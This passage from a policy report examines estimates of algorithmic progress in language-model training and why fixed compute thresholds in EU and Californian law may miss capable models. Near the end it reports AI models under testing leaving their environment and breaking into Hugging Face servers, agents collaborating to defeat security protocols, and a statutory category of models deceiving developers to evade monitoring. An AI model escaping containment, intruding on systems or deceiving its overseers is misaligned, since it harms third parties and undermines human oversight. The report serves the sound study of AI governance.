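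That figure is close to the one for pretraining, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three halving times: 8 months from Epoch AI, 7½ months implied by *The Price of Progress*, and 6 months implied by a guess from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only Epoch AI's figure measures training compute. Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for each answer tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Inference can therefore get cheaper while training compute rises, so a regulator cannot infer one trend from the other.

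### The estimates compared

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for algorithmic progress. The low end comes from text prediction up to 2023 and the high end from catch-up on benchmarks since then, so the range is not a margin of error around one number. The table converts halving times into annual factors. A factor of 3 means that the same performance requires a third of the compute, or costs a third as much, a year later.

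| Study | Quantity measured | Period | Annual factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | No interval given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for fixed accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–10 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, preferred equation | Pretraining compute for fixed loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
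| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, ten best equations | Same | 2012–2023 | 2.9 | 1.6–256 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for fixed capability across benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 (range across model families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Algorithmic progress implied by METR's time horizons | Up to 2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
| MIRI | Lowest training compute of any model at a given index score | 2023–2025 | 16 (median) to about 60 (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%, around an overall judgment of 20) |
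| *The Price of Progress* | Inference price at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, without hardware gains | Recent open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |

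## Controlled experiments that compare old and new training methods

Nobody trained a model using a 2016 method with 2023 levels of compute, so the historical record does not show how well it would have performed. Researchers can approach the question by training models with the old and new methods under otherwise equal conditions. This separates the method's contribution from growth in compute, which was difficult in the statistical studies. Such experiments are expensive, so researchers run them on small models. The largest training run described below used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

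### From two curves to one gain

The simplest design is an ablation. Researchers train a modern model, remove one innovation, train it again and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain at that scale. To find out whether the gain changes with scale, they train both versions with several compute budgets and fit a curve to each set of results. The usual curve is:

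L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls as compute grows. To compare two methods, researchers set their losses equal and solve for the ratio of compute:

gain = C_old / C_new = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) × C_old^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If both methods have the same α, the last exponent is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has a larger α, the gain grows with compute, so the innovation is scale-dependent.

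*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows how large the effect can be by fitting curves for the Transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For a modern Transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093. E is 1.9 for both. These values give a gain of roughly C_old^0.28 / 4,200.

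| LSTM's training compute | Loss reached | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 5.3 | 1.4 × 10^15 | about 7 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 3.7 | 1.1 × 10^18 | about 90 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 | 8 × 10^20 | about 1,200 |

The gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, even though neither method changes. It also depends on which model's compute is the starting point. A Transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP has a gain of about 19,000 on the same curves, because an LSTM would need about 2 × 10^28 FLOP to match it. The first row of the table is close to what the researchers measured, but the other two extend the curves far beyond the LSTM data.

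### Two changes behind most of the measured gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* first appeared in November 2025, and its researchers have since revised some of the figures. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred from past language models. They began with ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on a standard collection of web text, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

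| Innovation | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44 |
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after | Where the model rescales its internal values | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | How it rescales them | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05 |
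| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |

The gains were smaller still in combination. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with four components put back to their older forms. The modern version was only 1.33 times more efficient than the retro one, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the total gain was 7.9 times, compared with 21.7 from multiplication. The researchers suggest that an old component does worse in a modern model than among the parts it was designed for, so removing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributes.

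A gain of about 8-fold was far too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain, so the researchers tested whether gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. The retro and modern Transformers had nearly the same scaling slope (α of 0.089 and 0.093), and the researchers treat the gap between them as constant across scales. The LSTM's slope was clearly shallower. In the study's first version, the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer widened from about 6-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 26-fold at a loss of 4.4.

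The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. A recipe from 2020 put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study showed that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. The researchers calculated the effect of this switch from the published Chinchilla scaling law and didn't train models to test it. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

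The measured and calculated gains come to 3,360-fold when extended to the compute levels of 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes about 350-fold, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because successive gains multiply. The change in how compute is divided contributes about 3.7-fold (16%), and everything else contributes about 2.7-fold. The historical estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large as the total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could explain the gap, or the historical estimate could be too high.

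### How far the curves can stretch

According to an Epoch AI article by a co-author of the 22,000-fold estimate, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the study extends its curves to about 10^23. The article accepts that scale dependence probably explains part of the measured progress. Its main objection is that a slope measured over a small range of compute may not hold over the next five or six orders of magnitude. The study's "frontier" of about 10^23 FLOP is still well below the laws' thresholds because it comes from a trend line through notable models, not from the largest training runs.

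The study's sensitivity test shows that its estimate of the total gain depends heavily on the slopes. The researchers kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two scale-dependent changes made up most of it in each case. The finding that large training runs gained more than small ones is therefore much more certain than any estimate of how much more they gained.

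The slopes also depend on tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied how much the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, affects scaling laws fitted to small models. No law was visible with 4 settings tried at each size. The law was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models were the most sensitive, with 7.9% of settings coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

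*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tuned only the learning rate for each design, testing eight values at each of eleven sizes, and took most other settings from earlier work. The paper acknowledges that an extensive search might find an LSTM that scales better. But if poor tuning hurts the smallest models most, a badly tuned LSTM would seem to improve with compute faster than a well-tuned one.

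Lourie and colleagues also found that normalizing before each layer works better as models get larger. The earlier study had grouped this change with those it treated as constant, so its list of scale-dependent innovations may be too short. Lourie and colleagues caution against extrapolating loss from small models, even well-tuned ones, because small errors compound.

### Scale dependence in other innovations

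Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, proposed sorting innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help mostly at large scales. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into "experts" and use only a few for each token. They classed both as compute-dependent. The innovations they classed as compute-independent had much smaller gains, such as 1.7 times for rotary encoding.

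They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one innovation at a time.

| Innovation | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
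| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two innovations expected to need scale made the smaller model less efficient and made little difference to the larger one. That fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. Both gave the larger model a lower final loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1 by the study's own definition, so the reported gains of 0.93 and 0.96 are doubtful. The three supposedly scale-independent innovations together lost about half their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, so "independent" is a poor description. Two sizes are too few to show whether the decline continues.

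FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes by moving data around the chip more efficiently, but it did not change the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. Such innovations make training cheaper, but they do not change where a model falls relative to legal compute thresholds, which count operations.

Mixture-of-experts designs may be a more important case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assigns them a constant 2-fold gain, based on earlier papers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organization Forethought in August 2026, cites two studies with larger estimates, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

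The best-controlled recent evidence comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They tested model growth, in which a network gains layers partway through training, so the early part of the run requires less compute. They fitted a separate training recipe for each design so that differences in tuning would not distort the comparison.

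Compared with a standard Transformer, model growth had a gain of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21. Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25. Unlike the LSTM researchers, they checked their curve beyond the data used to fit it. A 7.4-billion-parameter model, trained with eight times the largest compute budget used in the fit, reached the predicted loss. This result supports extrapolating by about one order of magnitude, but the projection to 10^25 goes nearly four orders further.

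Their result shows that scale-dependent improvements continued after the Transformer, though new ones can be modest. Other innovations appear to give the same gain regardless of scale. For example, Chen and colleagues cite studies in which Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, makes training about 40% more efficient at every scale tested.

### Data, reinforcement learning and private methods

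Most of these experiments keep the training text fixed, because loss on one collection of text cannot be compared with loss on another. They therefore leave out progress from better data. Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster's website in September 2026, avoids this limitation by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of comparing their losses.

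The experiment used a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and paired old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data. Compute budgets ran from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold gain, while switching recipes gave only a 3.7-fold gain. Together the improvements came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, so here too the separate gains overstate the combined one.

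An annual factor of 1.57 means a halving time of about 18 months, much longer than the 8 months estimated from historical models. The slower rate may reflect the small scale of the experiment, since some recipes contain features meant for large models or long texts. Different training data would also do better on other benchmarks. The error bars leave out some of the uncertainty from limited tuning, and two of the single-year gains depend on extrapolation.

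Data improvements may also become less valuable with scale. Small models benefit from carefully selected text because they have little capacity, while large models can absorb text of mixed quality. If developers filter very strictly, a large model runs out of new text and has to repeat what remains. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped at low compute, but using all the data worked best with enough compute. If that holds generally, better filtering favors small training runs, unlike better architectures, which have mostly favored large ones.

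*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post that relies on the LSTM study to question estimates of rapid exponential progress, offers a rough check from a real case, the recent open training project nanochat. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about 1/600 of what OpenAI spent seven years earlier. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better use of the hardware for 2.5, better learning algorithms for 5 and better data for 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. Together they give a factor of 40 in seven years, or a halving time of about 16 months. This guess again attributes more of the compute savings to data than to algorithms.

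The same post estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have yielded less than a 10-fold efficiency gain. This estimate excludes methods that let models handle long texts, because their effect could not be quantified. The LSTM study also omits them, although the post argues that they should account for some of the gain in the historical record.

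Experiments with public training recipes also do not measure the compute saved by distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute. These experiments also cannot test methods that companies keep secret.

Reinforcement learning is the largest omission for current models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but its own experiments do not cover reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving early. This remains a judgment, because nobody has yet measured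 how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute, as others have for pretraining.

### What scale dependence means for thresholds

The drift formula uses one halving time, T, for every starting amount of compute, but T depends on that amount when improvements are scale-dependent. Forethought illustrates this with figures from the first version of the LSTM study. The total gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. The halving time is about 7 months in the first case and 13 months in the second. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the switch to Transformers.

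A higher threshold can therefore go out of date faster than a lower one. If a future innovation had the same pair of slopes as the LSTM and the Transformer, it would reduce the compute needed to match a 10^26 model by almost twice the factor it would for a 10^25 model. California's threshold would lose more of its original coverage than the EU's, and neither the 7-month nor the 13-month figure would be right for both. Model growth would have a smaller effect. By Chen and colleagues' projection, it would allow a model to match a standard Transformer trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

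The choice of baseline matters even more. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, if developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts model with more compute every year, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at the study's constant factor of 2 relative to an ordinary Transformer. Legislators chose the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 after leading developers had adopted Transformers and corrected the balance between model size and data. Historical rates that include those two changes may therefore exaggerate how quickly the thresholds will become outdated.

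However, the benchmark studies covering 2023 to 2025 compare Transformers with other Transformers, and most of their central estimates of progress are still at least threefold a year. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. The ablations show that architecture contributed less to steady progress than the historical averages implied, but they don't rule out fast progress from data and reinforcement learning, which they mostly did not test.

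The average rates probably overstate how much small developers gain from better architectures. Replacing an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7, while at 10^24 FLOP the reduction would have been more than a thousandfold. Scale-dependent improvements also become less helpful for reaching a fixed capability, because each improvement reduces the training compute required, and the next one has less effect at that smaller scale. Better data and distillation may make up for some of this.

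However, the developers most likely to produce a powerful model just below the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk train with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, at least 800 times more than the largest run in any of these experiments. They are large enough to benefit from most methods that depend on scale, so the slow progress measured in models of a few million parameters is a poor guide to what they can achieve.

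## What developers' disclosures and a 2026 incident show

Outside researchers cannot afford to test training methods at the scale of the largest models, and they do not know developers' private methods. Developers know how much compute each of their models took and how its loss compares with that of earlier models. They usually keep this information from competitors, but OpenAI and Anthropic published some of it in November and December 2026.

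### Leading models below the American threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Many took far less, according to a second report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

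California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, so most Claude models of 2026 appear to fall outside all three definitions. If Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer in California and keeps its company-wide duties. But California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a frontier model, so a company could release one of the most capable models of the year without having to publish a report on it.

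At least some of these models probably still meet the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which starts at 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, would bring more Claude models under regulation, and it could do so only if some of them reached it.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still regards compute as important to AI development, but a developer may use a great deal of it on experiments that improve its methods, and a threshold for single training runs does not count those experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who similarly attributes a very large part of the recent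 acceleration to compute efficiency.

In the post, McCandlish reports several frontier models below 10^26 FLOP. Even one would show that the American threshold misses some frontier models, without any assumptions about halving times or scaling laws.

McCandlish's statement that the models took less than 10^26 FLOP is not enough to calculate a rate of algorithmic progress. That requires a date and a compute total for each of two equally capable models, and McCandlish gave only an upper limit. If one model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an equally capable one, released later, took 10^25, the compute required would have fallen ninefold, about two years of progress at a halving time of eight months. If the later model had taken 8 × 10^25, there would have been hardly any progress. Both cases are consistent with McCandlish's statement. A model that advances the frontier also has no earlier model of equal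 capability to compare it with, so nobody can measure catch-up progress until another developer matches it.

Training runs could grow and still stay under the upper limit of 10^26 FLOP. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and a developer that doubled that in 2026 would use about 7.6 × 10^25.

McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or explain how Anthropic counts operations. The counting method matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at each task. A developer might include the operations that produce those attempts, count only the ones that adjust the model's parameters afterward, or omit reinforcement learning entirely. The total also depends on whether the developer includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as the EU does. A model slightly below 10^26 FLOP under one method could therefore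 be above it under another, although models far below the threshold are unlikely to cross it under any method.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Twelve days before McCandlish's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction would be the best single guide to progress in AI. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss and to base shared safety standards on it. He considers this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

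The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. A model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the usual convention, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

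Such a small difference in prediction can accompany a large difference in ability. Most tokens in a computer program are easy to guess from the preceding ones. The remaining loss comes largely from tokens that a model can predict only by working out what the program does.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop that took three years at the earlier rate takes about five months at the later one. METR left OpenAI's newest, unreleased model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on it.

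Anthropic responded with its own curve on the day of McCandlish's post. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that loss has fallen over time at Anthropic too. According to 机器之心, the curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. McCandlish's upper limit covers only models that Anthropic has released, so it does not show whether this latest improvement took more than 10^26 FLOP.

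Each company tests its models on its own code, and some codebases are easier to predict than others, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic is not comparable to the same loss at OpenAI. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable.

### From faster falling loss to better algorithms

A developer can lower a model's loss by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. The scaling curve from the controlled experiments, L = E + A × C^(−α), helps separate the two effects if C is redefined as effective compute.

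Let g be the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of training compute, and let a be the yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency. Effective compute then grows at the rate g + a. Differentiating the curve with respect to time gives:

yearly fall in loss = α × (L − E) × (g + a)

The middle factor, L − E, is the part of the loss that a developer can still remove. It shrinks as models improve. If compute and efficiency keep growing at the same pace, the loss therefore falls by less each year.

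OpenAI's curve instead fell seven times faster in 2026. If α and E stayed the same, g + a must have grown somewhat more than sevenfold, because L − E had already shrunk. These rates are logarithms, so multiplying them by seven means raising the yearly growth factor to the seventh power. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow 128-fold (2^7) a year, and if it had been growing fourfold, it would have to grow about 16,000-fold.

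No developer can expand its training runs at either pace for long, since the historical rate is only about fourfold a year. If effective compute grew 128-fold a year, the milder assumption, it grew about 38-fold in the nine months from February to November 2026. Even if OpenAI had used ten times as many operations by the end of that period, better algorithms would have had to supply the remaining factor of nearly four. This is the argument for treating the curve as evidence of fast algorithmic progress. The numbers only illustrate the method, because outsiders do not know α and E for OpenAI's test code or the compute behind each model.

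The flat part of the curve is also compatible with algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If efficiency tripled every year and OpenAI cut pretraining compute by the same factor, loss would have stayed the same. A company might well do this to save money on training and get smaller models that are cheaper to run. The loss curve would then be flat even though the compute needed to reach a given loss was falling quickly, which is what makes a fixed threshold outdated.

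### What else could explain the acceleration

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic account. It recalls that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model known as Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use newly available computing capacity, perhaps in several overlapping steps. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which would leave room for another large training run, since these usually take three to four months. gw thinks any other explanation has to improve on this one and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

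This account still includes algorithmic progress, but spreads it over a longer period. Loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in the second half of 2026. That is nearly twice METR's earlier rate, but only about a quarter of the later one. If gw is right, a regulator who extrapolated from the 2026 slope would mistake a one-time release of delayed improvements for a lasting rate of progress. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the same data to draw the more modest conclusion that pretraining still yields improvements.

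Developers could also lower the loss without any new method by changing the balance between model size and data. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than would be efficient for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A developer that moved back toward a larger model and less text would get a lower loss from the same number of operations, but the model would cost more to run. The training compute for a given loss would fall, as it does with better algorithms, but a developer can make this change only once.

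Developers can also continue training an existing model on more text and release the result under a new name. The new model's loss reflects the compute used in both stages, so an analyst who compared it with the compute of the latest stage alone would greatly overstate the training method's efficiency. California's law avoids this mistake in principle by adding the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, but a loss curve does not show where one model's training ended and another's began.

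Gains from new data are harder to classify. Better selection of training text counts as algorithmic progress, but OpenAI's graph shows loss on code. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that if OpenAI's recent models trained on a larger share of code, they would predict code better without improving as much at anything else.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the objection on 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and a mixed collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, and loss predicted capability about equally well whichever collection was used. The focus on code is therefore probably not the main reason for the shape of OpenAI's curve, although OpenAI's models could differ from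 these.

The measurement itself may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary produces fewer and longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would have raised the measured loss in 2024 and hidden some of the progress before 2026. The earlier line would then be too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high. The change would not explain why loss fell so steeply afterward. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, while Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

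The ratio is imprecise in any case, because only a few of the 13 models, those released since February 2026, determine the second slope. It is more certain that OpenAI's base models improved far more in 2026 than in the two years before. Working out how much of that improvement came from efficiency would require compute totals that OpenAI has not published.

Anthropic's two disclosures are more useful together. If most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a huge increase in compute cannot explain their improvement over earlier models, unless the earlier runs were very small. Anthropic would have to publish only a few more numbers, including the compute of at least one older Claude model with a known loss, for its curve to yield a direct estimate of algorithmic progress at frontier scale.

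### Gains that the loss curves leave out

Reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan stresses, because developers measure the loss on the base model. Kaplan compares loss with AECI, an index of overall capability. The table uses the figures in oaoage's summary.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
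| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their base models predict text almost equally well. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss curve therefore understates how much capability a developer can get from a given amount of pretraining. Ivanov found the same pattern in open-weight models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on a similar index from Epoch AI rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models.

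California and the EU both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but without totals for each model, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many operations the gains from reinforcement learning required. GPT-4.5 owed its lower loss to its greater size, according to Mowshowitz, but o3 surpassed it by 12 points. A regulator who looked only at pretraining, as Heim and Koessler once recommended, would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 as the more dangerous model, even though it was the weaker one.

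### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal testing left their test environment and gained unauthorized access to the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 was already in force, but the state held that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

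That position leaves open which requirement the incident failed to meet. SB 53 requires a report only if the model exceeds the compute threshold and the event fits the statute's definition of a critical safety incident.

According to IT之家's account of the post, McCandlish wrote that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law because the law relied on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone. If this is correct, an OpenAI model trained below the threshold was capable of breaking into another company's systems, and the problem is not limited to Anthropic's unusually efficient training. But McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so the claim cannot be based on Anthropic's own knowledge of OpenAI's models.

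The definition of an incident could have produced the same result. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that developers generally have to report unauthorized access or loss of control when it leads to injuries or damages. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An intrusion can reveal a dangerous capability without injuring anyone. The statute includes one kind of incident that requires no injury, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The behavior must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test meant to provoke it.

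This definition is narrower than legislators' stated purpose for the reporting duty. The legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, that timely reports would help the government respond to emerging advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. The California State Assembly committee's analysis described the aim as tracking severe or high-risk events. Two models leaving a test environment and entering another company's servers is a good example of both such a capability and such an event, whether or not the intrusion causes physical harm.

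OpenAI's reaction also focused more on what kind of event occurs and when than on the amount of compute. In August 2026 the company asked California to require monitoring of new models while developers are still training and evaluating them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the monitoring would look for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a concern that costly new rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

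Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have kept to the original draft, SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also defined the models it covered by a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a $100 million cost test. If the OpenAI models were below 10^26, SB 1047's main definition would have excluded them too. Its wider safety duties would have helped only if the compute threshold was not what kept the models from being covered.

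California has since reviewed the law. In September 2026, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. The California Government Operations Agency then prepared recommendations with a group of experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the agency's report, calls for wider incident reporting and for baseline standards for all AI companies. Wider reporting would address a definition of incidents that is too narrow, and baseline standards could address a threshold that is too high. The announcement does not specify whether the definition or the threshold excluded the July incident.

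Whether the OpenAI models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train determines what an amendment would need to change. If they did, lowering the threshold would have made no difference, and only a broader definition of an incident would have required a report. If they took less and the event also did not meet the definition, legislators would have to change both. Proof that the models were below the threshold would be evidence from a second developer that 10^26 misses dangerous capabilities. It would not show how fast the compute needed for those capabilities is falling, because calculating that requires the models' actual training compute and an earlier model with the same capabilities for comparison.

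## How well thresholds select the models that matter: critics and defenders

Heim and Koessler call a compute threshold underinclusive if it misses dangerous models that took fewer operations to train, as California's may have done in the Hugging Face incident. They call it overinclusive if it captures models that took more operations but pose no unusual danger.

A regulator who lowers the compute threshold misses fewer dangerous models but captures more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. Both errors can grow even if the threshold stays the same, because they have different causes.

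### Two errors that can grow together

A fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models, mainly because algorithms improve. Even if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves only every 16 months, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 now takes less than a third as much.

Some dangerous models were below the threshold from the start. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. When researchers reversed its goal to look for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Similar tools could help someone develop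 a biological weapon. President Biden's order therefore had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No threshold meant for general-purpose models would catch such tools, however often regulators updated it.

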